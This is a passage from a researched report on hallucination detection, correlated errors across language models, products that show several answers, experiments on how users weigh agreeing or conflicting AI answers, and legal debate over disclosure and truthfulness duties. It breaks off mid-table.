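Other recent work finds the same weakness in semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) drew ten samples per question from Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on a reading comprehension test. For about 12% of the model's false answers, all ten samples were identical, so the entropy was zero. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these errors stubborn and argues that any measure based on disagreement between samples must miss them. *The Detectability Gap* (2026)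 found that confidently repeated errors form a distinct group, whose size varies by model. These errors were harder to detect than others, both by comparing samples and by examining how a single answer took shape.

The term "confabulation" is confusing because researchers use it for nearly opposite kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it for the errors that semantic entropy can catch, which are only some of a model's false answers, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however someone phrases the question, and separates these from errors that disappear with rewording.

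This distinction suggests an easy extra check: rephrasing the question instead of repeating it. If the answer changes, the model evidently had no stable answer, even if ten samples of the original wording agreed. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes changing the model instead, by training it to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. Neither approach can catch an error that the model repeats however the question is worded.

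### Asking different models

Comparing answers from different models could in principle expose their steady errors. Suppose a second model has the same profile as the one in the example, with 80 strong questions, 10 coin-tosses and 10 steady errors. If its weak questions are unrelated to the first model's, one sample from each model will agree on about 70 questions, and 95% of those answers will be right. If both models have the same weak questions, agreed answers have only an 86% chance of being right, which is slightly worse than with three samples from one model.

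Real models fall between these extremes, but they share far more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

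The overlap also appears in newer models. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 out of 12, which could be due to chance. The overlap can be greater in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

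A panel of similar models is therefore worth fewer votes than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models assess 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent voters that a panel of k members is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

The nine models are equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones because their errors are correlated. Adding more models would barely help, since 100 with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

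Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, it is 9.8%. Using a more accurate second model can reduce this share more than using one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share to 8.2%, while replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

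Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

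The researchers also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester separately presents a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The researchers applied this check to the models' written answers and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

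Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On graduate science questions without answer options, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of questions. A system that picks one of the models' answers will be wrong on all of these questions. But if their wrong answers differed, a reader who saw them side by side would at least have a warning.

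Chen found that when models were equally good, a mixed group did better than repeated samples from one model. But models are seldom equally good, and it is hard to tell in advance which one to believe. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question, and none closed more than a small part of that gap. One of them, a language model that read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, picked the same top model for every question.

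### Products that showed several answers

Google's chatbot Bard, released to the public in 2023, was the best-known product to offer several answers. A button marked "View other drafts" showed three responses to the same prompt. Google presented them as a convenience, telling users in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that they could "pick the best starting point". Google did not suggest comparing the drafts to gauge Bard's confidence in its factual claims.

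In April 2023 Google changed Bard to show drafts that were "more distinct from each other", to help with "creative explorations" (Google, *Release Notes*, 2026). 9to5Google's *Google’s next Bard update brings ‘more variety’ to drafts* (2023) reported that the drafts had often contained little additional information. The change made comparing drafts less meaningful, because differences that a developer introduces deliberately do not show how uncertain the model is. A reviewer for Digital Trends found the drafts excellent for poems but not very useful for facts. When the reviewer asked for lunch spots in St. Louis, the alternatives were similar lists with a few places swapped.

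That September, Google began occasionally showing two drafts side by side and asking which one the user preferred, so the extra answer now helped Google improve Bard. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024 and said that its collaborative features would remain. In December 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to its highest-paying subscribers. This mode explores several hypotheses at once while it reasons, but Google's announcement does not mention showing them to the user.

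More recent products compare different models. In February 2026 the search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which the technology news site CIOL describes as an attempt to save users from switching between models and comparing the answers themselves. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends a question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model combines their responses into a single answer. A combined answer is easier to read, but it can hide disagreement that would have warned the reader. The Thomson Reuters article argues for preserving disagreement.

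Microsoft's Copilot assistant does this in a feature also called Model Council, which is available only to customers in an early-access programme. GPT and Claude each research the same question and write a full report. The user can read both reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. Microsoft says the feature lets people choose between the reports, or combine them, "with higher confidence". The summary of differences could well justify that confidence, because it shows the user what to check. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence, since GPT and Claude models share errors and both may have read the same web page.

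## How users respond to several answers

Showing several answers calibrates trust only if people treat agreement as fairly weak evidence and disagreement as a reason to check. In experiments, most people follow answers that agree. Conflicting answers make people more cautious in some designs and have no effect in others. This caution tends to make them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

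### Conflicting passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The answer is the United Kingdom, but in a pilot only about one person in five knew or guessed it. Participants gave their own answer and then read one, two or three passages presented as the work of a fictional assistant called Infomigo. GPT-3.5 wrote the passages, some naming the United Kingdom and some Germany, and the researchers edited them to differ only in the country and related details.

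The table counts people whose first answer contradicted the passages, or the majority of them.

| What they read | Began wrong and adopted the right answer | Began right and adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When no passages conflicted, 54 of 57 people gave up their own answer. A single passage persuaded 14 of 15 people, so adding passages that agreed with it could hardly persuade more. When three passages conflicted, only 38 of 54 people adopted the answer that most of the passages gave.

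This caution did not depend on whether the majority was right. Conflict lowered the share of people who accepted a right answer from 95% to 71%, and raised the share who kept their own right answer from 5% to 31%, though the second comparison includes only 35 people. Equal caution in both cases prevents more corrections than mistakes when most people who disagree with the majority are wrong, as they were here. Participants were not allowed to look up the laureates, but outside the experiment someone who noticed the conflict could have done so.

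Lee and colleagues also report that conflict between passages raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations and lowered people's rating of the AI's capacity by 0.16. They measured comprehension with three questions about the passages, including which country had the most laureates, and estimated the effect of conflict with a regression that held other factors constant. The gain in comprehension was significant with two passages but not with three.

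The evidence for that gain is weak. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the gain appeared only when the regression accounted for how many passages were right. Because two passages conflict only when one is right and the other wrong, the regression cannot separate the effect of conflict from the effect of seeing exactly one right passage. People who read one right and one wrong passage may have scored better than those who read two wrong ones because they had seen the right answer. The two effects can be separated with three passages, since the majority can be right with or without a dissenting passage, and the gain disappeared in that case.

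Some participants described reading more carefully. One wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". Others relied on how many passages agreed, including one who felt confident because two of the three had named Germany.

### Trust in a model that varies

The fall in the AI's rated capacity is a loss of trust in the system as a whole, which may be deserved but does not help anyone decide which answer to believe. In a much smaller experiment, Swoopes and colleagues recruited 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each person one of four questions. Everyone saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences. After each display, they completed questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the system seemed. None of these ratings differed significantly between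 the three displays.

With 19 people, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Each person also worked on the same question three times, so half of them had already read 20 answers before they rated the single one. The interviews are more useful because they show that people can draw opposite conclusions from varied answers. One participant, who saw conflicting solutions to the puzzle about Keira and Clarissa, decided the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the variety showed that the model was "really knowledgeable", whether or not all the facts were true.

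A third participant, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted a larger set of answers more because it would always include one they approved of. Choosing this way may be harmless with advice, but on a factual question it would let people pick the answer they already believed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

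Users responded more uniformly when the answers were consistent. One person, asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that if the main answer never changed, they "wouldn't even check Google". Another assumed that ten matching answers meant the model was using a reliable source or database. The answers were right in this case, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer consistently.

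### Whether extra advice improves decisions

Tsuchiya and Baba measured users' decisions instead of their impressions. In the main part of their experiment, 260 online workers in Japan each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. One group judged income, another judged reoffending, and a third predicted whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again. The AIs were decision trees, not language models. Decision trees are simple programs that make predictions through a series of tests, such as whether a person is over 40. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations that accompanied the predictions.

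With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The gains are also small compared with what people could have achieved by always following a single adviser, which would have made them right in 70% of cases. The typical person in the dating group fell short of that even with three advisers.

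In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that showing people a second opinion alongside an AI's advice did not significantly change their accuracy. In the first experiment, 428 American online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Those who also saw another worker's judgement followed the AI's wrong answers less often than those who saw only its advice, but they also rejected more of its right answers and took longer over each review. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

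The other workers' poor judgement explains much of this. Lu and colleagues chose some who seldom agreed with the AI. The group that agreed least contradicted it on an average of 14 of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was wrong about only five, at least nine of those 14 objections were mistaken. Second opinions this poor give people a reason to doubt the AI when it is right.

### Agreement and disagreement compared

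In some of these experiments, people responded strongly to agreement and weakly to disagreement. The clearest evidence comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which used a recent model, GPT-5.1, and real advertisements from a German used-car website. The model assessed each asking price three times: from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together. All 240 participants saw the third assessment, which was the AI's advice, and half of them also saw the other two.

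Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the right answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the first two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice any more likely to be right, and a sensible person who knew this would have ignored the agreement.

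| The photo and technical assessments | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but people did not see them | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed, and people saw them | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed, but people did not see them | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed, and people saw them | 69.4% | 53.3% |

People were more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, when they saw agreement, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect. The difference between these two effects was far too large to attribute to chance, although the figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars of each kind.

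The experiment has other limits. In ordinary use, agreement usually carries some information, as in the earlier example of three samples, so following it more often would be partly justified. Participants never learned whether they had judged a car correctly, so they could not find out how much a disagreement meant. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether people looked at the extra assessments, so some may have missed the disagreement rather than dismissed it.

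With the panels of decision trees, people whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to the majority's answer at the rates in the table below. For comparison, the second column shows how often the majority would be right if each adviser were 70% accurate, their errors were independent, and the two options were equally likely before any advice. Each adviser in the majority multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3, and each dissenter divides them by 7/3, so this figure depends only on how many more advisers there are in the majority than dissenters.

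| Advisers for and against | Majority right, if independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Three unanimous advisers raised switching by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with a single adviser, while a 2–1 split lowered it by only 5 to 10. The used cars showed the same imbalance, but here it is not obviously a mistake. If the advisers were independent, a 2–1 majority would be as reliable as one adviser, so people should treat the two alike.

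However, the advisers were not independent, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases. The agreement rates imply that the three income advisers were unanimous in roughly two thirds of cases, whereas independent advisers would have been unanimous in 37%. A unanimous answer was therefore less likely to be correct than the calculated 93%. The advisers probably also disagreed more often on harder cases, where some extra caution makes sense.

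Unanimity also led people to abandon right answers. People in the income group who started with the right answer kept it 49% of the time when one adviser disagreed with them, but only 21% of the time when three unanimous advisers did. The rate fell from 73% to 42% in the reoffending group and from 56% to 32% in the dating group. But unanimity also made people accept right advice more often, and because unanimous advisers were usually right, people were generally better off deferring to them.

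A single dissenter reduced this deference, and Tsuchiya and Baba regard the reduction as a benefit. In the reoffending task, however, when one of the five dissented, people accepted correct advice 35% of the time instead of 68%, and they were no better at keeping their own correct answers.

A 3–2 split discouraged people more than a 2–1 split did, although the majority leads by one in both. After a 3–2 split, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones on any task. The researchers attribute this to confusion, and one participant complained of it. But people's average ratings of how much the AIs confused them hardly depended on how many AIs advised them. Those ratings covered all 50 cases, so they might not reflect confusion over the close ones.

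Disagreement among AIs may affect people's confidence more than their decisions. In the dating group, confidence rose by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale after advice from one AI and by 0.40 after unanimous advice from three. When the three split, it fell by 0.22. Someone who measured only users' confidence might conclude that a chatbot's warnings worked, even if people's final choices had barely changed.

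The other experiments fit less well with the idea that agreement increases reliance more than disagreement reduces it. Conflict between passages about Nobel laureates clearly made people more cautious. In the film-review experiment, even second opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, on 77% of reviews, reduced people's overall reliance on it. If agreement always had the stronger effect, those opinions should have increased reliance. The interviews about ten GPT-4 answers include examples of both reactions, but there are too few interviews to settle the matter.

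One possible explanation is that people respond to disagreement when they have to choose between the answers themselves. The AI gave readers of conflicting passages no final verdict, and the film reviewers had to decide between two complete judgements. The car buyers always had one overall recommendation, which appeared to have resolved the conflict. No experiment has compared these arrangements directly. If the explanation is right, a product that merges several models' answers into one and mentions their differences underneath will give users less warning than one that shows the separate answers side by side.

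Contradictions within a single explanation may affect users differently from disagreement between answers. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Such a contradiction gives the reader something specific to check, whereas a three-to-two split between answers does not show which side is wrong.

### Conformity to a panel of AIs

People might follow a panel because they take its agreement as evidence (informational conformity) or because they feel uncomfortable standing apart from a group (normative conformity). Designers could correct informational conformity by giving users better information about how independent the advisers are, but this would do little about normative conformity.

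Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested for group pressure on questions without a right answer. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The arguments were the same in every group, whether one chatbot made them all or several took turns. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of apparent speakers.

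When chatbots disagreed with a participant, a group of three moved the participant's opinion 0.51 points towards their own on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot moved it 0.16 points away. Five chatbots had no more effect than three, and some participants who talked to five moved further from the chatbots' position. Participants who talked to several chatbots also reported more pressure to agree. These results are only suggestive, because each group had only about 30 people and the effect was significant for opinions on video games but not on self-driving cars.

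The panels of decision trees produced much less sign of social pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's average rating of how pushy the AIs seemed stayed below 2 for every task and panel size. People who felt more pressure followed the majority significantly more in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance. One participant treated the majority's answer as evidence, explaining that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it".

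Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 people three advisers with photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational style. If people were conforming to a social group, these features might have strengthened the effect. They changed neither accuracy nor reliance, although people in the dating group found the humanlike advisers more useful.

For factual questions, then, the larger danger is probably that people correctly see how many answers agree but misjudge how strong that evidence is. Ten samples from one model are not ten independent sources, and the chatbots in the opinion experiment together presented no more arguments than a single chatbot did. A developer who wanted to mislead people could exploit this by presenting one model's output under several names.

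### Reading load

Each extra answer adds reading time. The passages about Nobel laureates were up to 180 words long, so at 250 words a minute, one could take about 45 seconds to read and three a little over two minutes. Lee and colleagues suspect that readers of three passages skimmed them, which would explain why the third did not help comprehension. The order of the passages also mattered, as people did worse on the main question when the first one was wrong.

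Skimming may also explain why Swoopes and colleagues found no significant rise in reported workload when participants were given ten answers, though reading ten properly must take more effort than reading one. Participants had at most two minutes for a single answer and four minutes for ten answers without highlighting, so they had much less time per answer with the longer set. The panel experiment avoided this problem by making people identify the features each adviser had used before they could continue. Ordinary chatbot users face no such test and would probably take in less of what the second and third advisers wrote.

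Lee and colleagues recommend a single answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two answers when it is less reliable. They base this on a simulation that resampled their own data to imitate models of different accuracy, so the recommendation depends on one question about Nobel prizes. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for differences between questions. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may still be unreliable on the few questions whose answers a user most needs to check, and a second answer would be most useful for those questions.

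People would have much less to read if they saw another answer only when they asked for one. In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues let some of 336 people request a second opinion on each film review. Those who did so at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers than comparable people without the option, and did not reject more of its right ones. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The people who asked for second opinions may have differed from those who did not, and people with the option, taken as a whole, still followed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. The result is still encouraging for features like Bard's drafts button.

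### Aids for comparing answers

People who already consult several models want help comparing the answers. *LLMartini* (2025) studied such users and found that they look for broader information and points they would not have thought of. When the answers overlapped, they wanted an easy way to see the differences. Many also combined parts of several answers into one. This is a good way to write an essay, but it can be risky with facts because the combined text may contain incompatible claims.

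The simplest aid is colour highlighting. Swoopes and colleagues tested highlights that marked what the answers had in common and found no measurable effect on trust or workload. Marking the differences makes more sense for catching errors, since a reader who sees "1887" and "1889" highlighted in otherwise identical paragraphs knows what to look up. Lee and colleagues propose adding such highlights gradually and labelling each difference by type. In 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers, they found that mere rewording was the most common difference, so highlighting every changed word would make the few changes that mattered hard to find.

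*RELIC* (2023) describes an interface that draws several samples from a model, checks how far they agree with the claims in one main text, and shows the user the results. In a study with an early OpenAI model, people often searched the other samples for evidence and edited the text to see how the consistency changed. The tool saves people from reading every sample in full, but they could easily mistake a high consistency score for proof that a claim is true.

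Lee and colleagues also propose grouping the samples by answer and showing one passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the share of samples that gave it. Readers would then compare two passages instead of ten, and could tell a 9–1 split from a 5–4 one. Tsuchiya and Baba would likewise draw attention to the minority view. They suggest having the AIs debate, then showing the user a summary of the arguments on each side, but warn that a summary can filter out the disagreement it is meant to explain.

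Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't persuade people without good reason. This would not be enough, because people in their own study ignored the conflicts they saw. Users might also learn that no warning means the assessments agree. The researchers therefore recommend explaining why the assessments disagree and what that implies for reliability. For a used car, a note might say that the photographs show little wear but the mileage is high for the price, and that the advice is wrong more often in such cases. The developer would first need to measure whether disagreement does go with more errors.

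## Whether such disclosures should be required

The European Union and California already require developers to describe their training data. Neither law requires a chatbot to show several answers or assess its sources. The case for a broader requirement to help users rests on four premises: users cannot judge fluent answers without help, providers have the information users lack, disclosing it is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents, and disclosure improves users' decisions.

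### The argument for a duty

On the first premise, Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many people take fluency as a sign of truth, especially in search engines and email programs they already trust. The screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues supports this, since people rated right answers barely higher than wrong ones. An optimist would reply that people will learn. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, report on a 2023 meeting of 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, where one participant recalled similar panics about Wikipedia and Google that came to nothing. Others answered that a chatbot's weaknesses vary so much between subjects that knowing about them in general does little to help people judge a particular answer.

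A better objection is that people can check answers when they try. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. People without an AI searched the internet for an estimated 93% of the questions and got 74% right. People who saw answers from an AI that was right half the time did their own search for only 19% and got 64% right. They could have found the answers, but seeing the AI's reply seems to have removed their reason to look. The premise should therefore be that users *do not* judge fluent answers well, rather than that they cannot, and this still gives some support to a duty to disclose.

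The second premise is true of training data, because only the provider knows what is in a closed corpus, what instructions it gave the people who scored the model's outputs, and how the model did in internal tests. But the provider usually doesn't know which answers are wrong, or it could correct them. Most participants at the 2023 meeting agreed that developers lack information too, because many faults appear only when people use the system. Users can also ask a question twice without the provider's help, and outsiders can judge a newspaper's credibility as well as OpenAI can.

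The third premise should weigh the burden of disclosure only against the harm that disclosure would prevent. The burden can be small, since a provider writes a training-data summary once for each model, and adding a link takes almost no work when the software already has the address. The harm from false answers can be serious. ChatGPT named an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed non-existent cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court penalized them. But disclosure might not have prevented this, because the lawyers could already have looked up the cases, and a label might not have persuaded them to.

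The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, for which the evidence is mixed. The best support comes from the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, in which links improved people's decisions. But a law that only required links would not guarantee links as good as Theta's.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a much broader duty that covers the answers themselves. They want to reduce what they call careless speech, which is an answer to a factual question that the system presents as authoritative and that has at least one of these faults:

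- It contains errors or inventions.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint where several exist.
- It omits context that the reader needs.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It has no references.
- Its references are not based on the texts they name.
- It summarizes its sources inaccurately.

A correct answer can therefore be careless if it hides doubt or gives no source. The paper says a model should signal uncertainty when, for example, its training data contains little on a question or its answers to the question vary. The provider would have to act on the same facts that disclosing training data and showing several answers are meant to reveal to users.

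Wachter and colleagues worry most about small errors that accumulate. They point to the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by translating English word by word. When they asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote as though the language were accented English. Such errors spread false knowledge, even though they cause nobody an obvious injury.

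Despite its title, the paper proposes a duty to minimize careless speech, not to guarantee truth. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", draw on varied and representative sources, report publicly on how they do this, and consult local people about contentious subjects. The University of Oxford's press release, *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), adds openness about training data and fine-tuning, built-in fact checking, and confidence scores. The proposal does not set an error rate above which a provider would break the law.

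The researchers found no general duty to tell the truth in EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be free of false content. Narrower duties bind advertisers, journalists and scientists. Among the laws on free expression, the researchers consider those on archives and libraries the most promising model, because people use chatbots to look up history and facts. Many countries require archives to keep accurate records, but these duties seldom apply to private companies. Product liability law fits poorly because careless speech rarely causes a loss that one person can prove.

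The closest precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued because Google suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. Two lower courts ruled against him, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour. The court recognised that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, not established facts, but it held that users expect them to have some real connection with the name. It also held Google responsible because the company prepared and ranked the suggestions.

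That ruling supports only a narrow duty. Google had to act once someone told it about a false suggestion, but did not have to check suggestions in advance. The chairman also won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, which an error such as a wrong treaty date would not do. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) explains that courts elsewhere have disagreed about automated text. An English judge ruled in 2009 that Google was not the publisher of defamatory search snippets, partly because no human reviewed them. A Canadian court followed this reasoning, but an Australian court rejected it because search engines work exactly as their owners intend. Binns and Edwards consider the English ruling questionable today.

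Critics of truth duties mostly object that the state would have to decide what is true, although they were not replying to this paper. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents the argument that government should leave people to judge truth for themselves. Participants at the 2023 meeting preferred rules for particular sectors to broad "truthfulness obligations", and expected official standards for identifying misinformation to face First Amendment challenges. They also heard that companies selling to businesses already have a commercial reason to make models truthful. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University warns that liability for false statements also discourages lawful speech. A chatbot provider facing such liability might make its chatbot refuse more questions.

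Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth, and that the duty they propose concerns how a system arrives at its claims and justifies them. This answers part of the objection, because a regulator can check whether a cited page contains a claim without deciding whether the claim is true. But somebody has to decide what counts as "ground truth" and which subjects are open enough to need several viewpoints. Bailey, for example, wants chatbots to present alternative views in general but give authoritative guidance on vaccine safety.

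The proposal would be harder to defend legally in the United States. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) treats a developer's choice of training data and guardrails as expressive speech. If courts agree, a duty to use more varied sources would look like interference with an editor. An opinion article in Live Science criticizes companies for claiming free-speech protection for chatbots' text in some cases and calling it the product of just a tool in others. A requirement to state facts about a product is easier to defend than control over its answers, though even this is disputed, as the challenge to California's law shows.

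### Responsibility, cost and incentives

Disclosure could also let providers pass responsibility to users. On a help page that Wachter and colleagues reproduce, Google told Gemini users to check answers with a button that searches the web. It also warned that the button makes mistakes and that the page it finds may contradict the answer, and told users to evaluate that page too. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that OpenAI's terms make users responsible for outputs, including whether those outputs break the law. A provider required to list its sources could argue that anyone misled by an answer should have read them.

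Lawmakers can state that disclosure is no defence against liability. The German court took a similar approach when it held Google responsible even though informed users knew how autocomplete worked. Without such a rule, the effect of disclosure on liability is uncertain. In health care, *Large Language Models and User Trust* (2024) treats openness about a system's limits as one factor in dividing liability between the provider and the clinician. A clear warning might therefore reduce the provider's share, while a misleading one might increase it.

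The objection about cost applies mainly to showing several answers. Generating five answers takes about five times as much computing as generating one. A provider could limit the expense by producing extra answers only for factual questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations with chatbots that search the web and found that simple factual look-ups made up 19.3% of prompts. Generating five answers only for those prompts would raise the total cost by about 77% if all answers were equally long, and by less in practice because answers to look-ups are short.

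Extra answers also take time to read. A system could show them only when they conflict, but it would still have to generate them all.

Providers' incentives are a more serious problem, because users seem to reward citations that do not support the answer. In *Search Arena*, people compared answers from two anonymous models and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers used about 12,000 votes to estimate how each feature of an answer was related to winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209 (zero would mean no relation), so answers with more citations tended to win.

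The researchers then had a language model check the cited pages in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was almost the same for citations that supported their claims (0.285) as for irrelevant ones (0.273). Answers that cited social media or community sites such as Substack also did slightly better than average, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The Wikipedia result may be reasonable, since encyclopedia articles are often too broad or too old for a question about the news.

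These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason. But developers use people's preferences to train models, and a company that followed these votes would have little reason to remove useless links. A law that only required answers to show sources could make this worse by giving companies a legal reason to add more links. A law could instead require companies to publish an outside auditor's measurement of how often their citations support the claims. Bailey suggests changing the incentives more directly, by penalizing companies for confident errors and recognizing models that admit uncertainty or decline to answer.

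### Better accuracy and stated uncertainty

Stated uncertainty may be a good alternative to these labels, since an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" needs no extra reading. In the medical experiment, the researchers added doubt to a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers for some participants. Participants whose AI expressed doubt in the first person got 72.8% of questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no doubt. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", produced a smaller increase, to 67.9%, which could have been due to chance.

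Random doubt probably helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong. When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised the share of people's final answers that were correct from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, doubt lowered the share from 92.2% to 89.2%. For impersonal doubt, the changes were from 32.8% to 48.0% and from 94.8% to 83.1%. If people responded in the same way to more accurate chatbots, these would be the results:

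| Chatbot | Correct final answers, first-person wording | Correct final answers, impersonal wording |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, no doubt | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| 80% accurate, doubt on every answer | 81.8% | 76.1% |
| 80% accurate, doubt on wrong answers only | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| 90% accurate, no doubt | 87.3% | 88.6% |

Making the chatbot 90% accurate helps more than marking every wrong answer perfectly, which no real system can do. The calculation is rough because it relies on only four questions the chatbot got right and four it got wrong. It still shows why companies should prioritize accuracy when they can improve it, and why warnings need to become more selective as models improve.

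Companies may be reluctant to add such warnings voluntarily, because first-person doubt lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Even so, Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket rules on stated uncertainty until there is more research.

Accuracy and disclosure can also be compatible. A company's claim that its model is 90% accurate is itself a disclosure, and outsiders need access to the model to check the claim.

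### Purposes that do not depend on users' trust

A disclosure can be useful even if ordinary users never read it. An illustrator's lawyer needs to know which collections a company used to train its model, whether or not the disclosure affects anyone's trust in the chatbot. Auditors, scientists and journalists also need information that would not help someone reading an answer about a snake plant.

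| Purpose | Training-data disclosure | Several answers | Assessment of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
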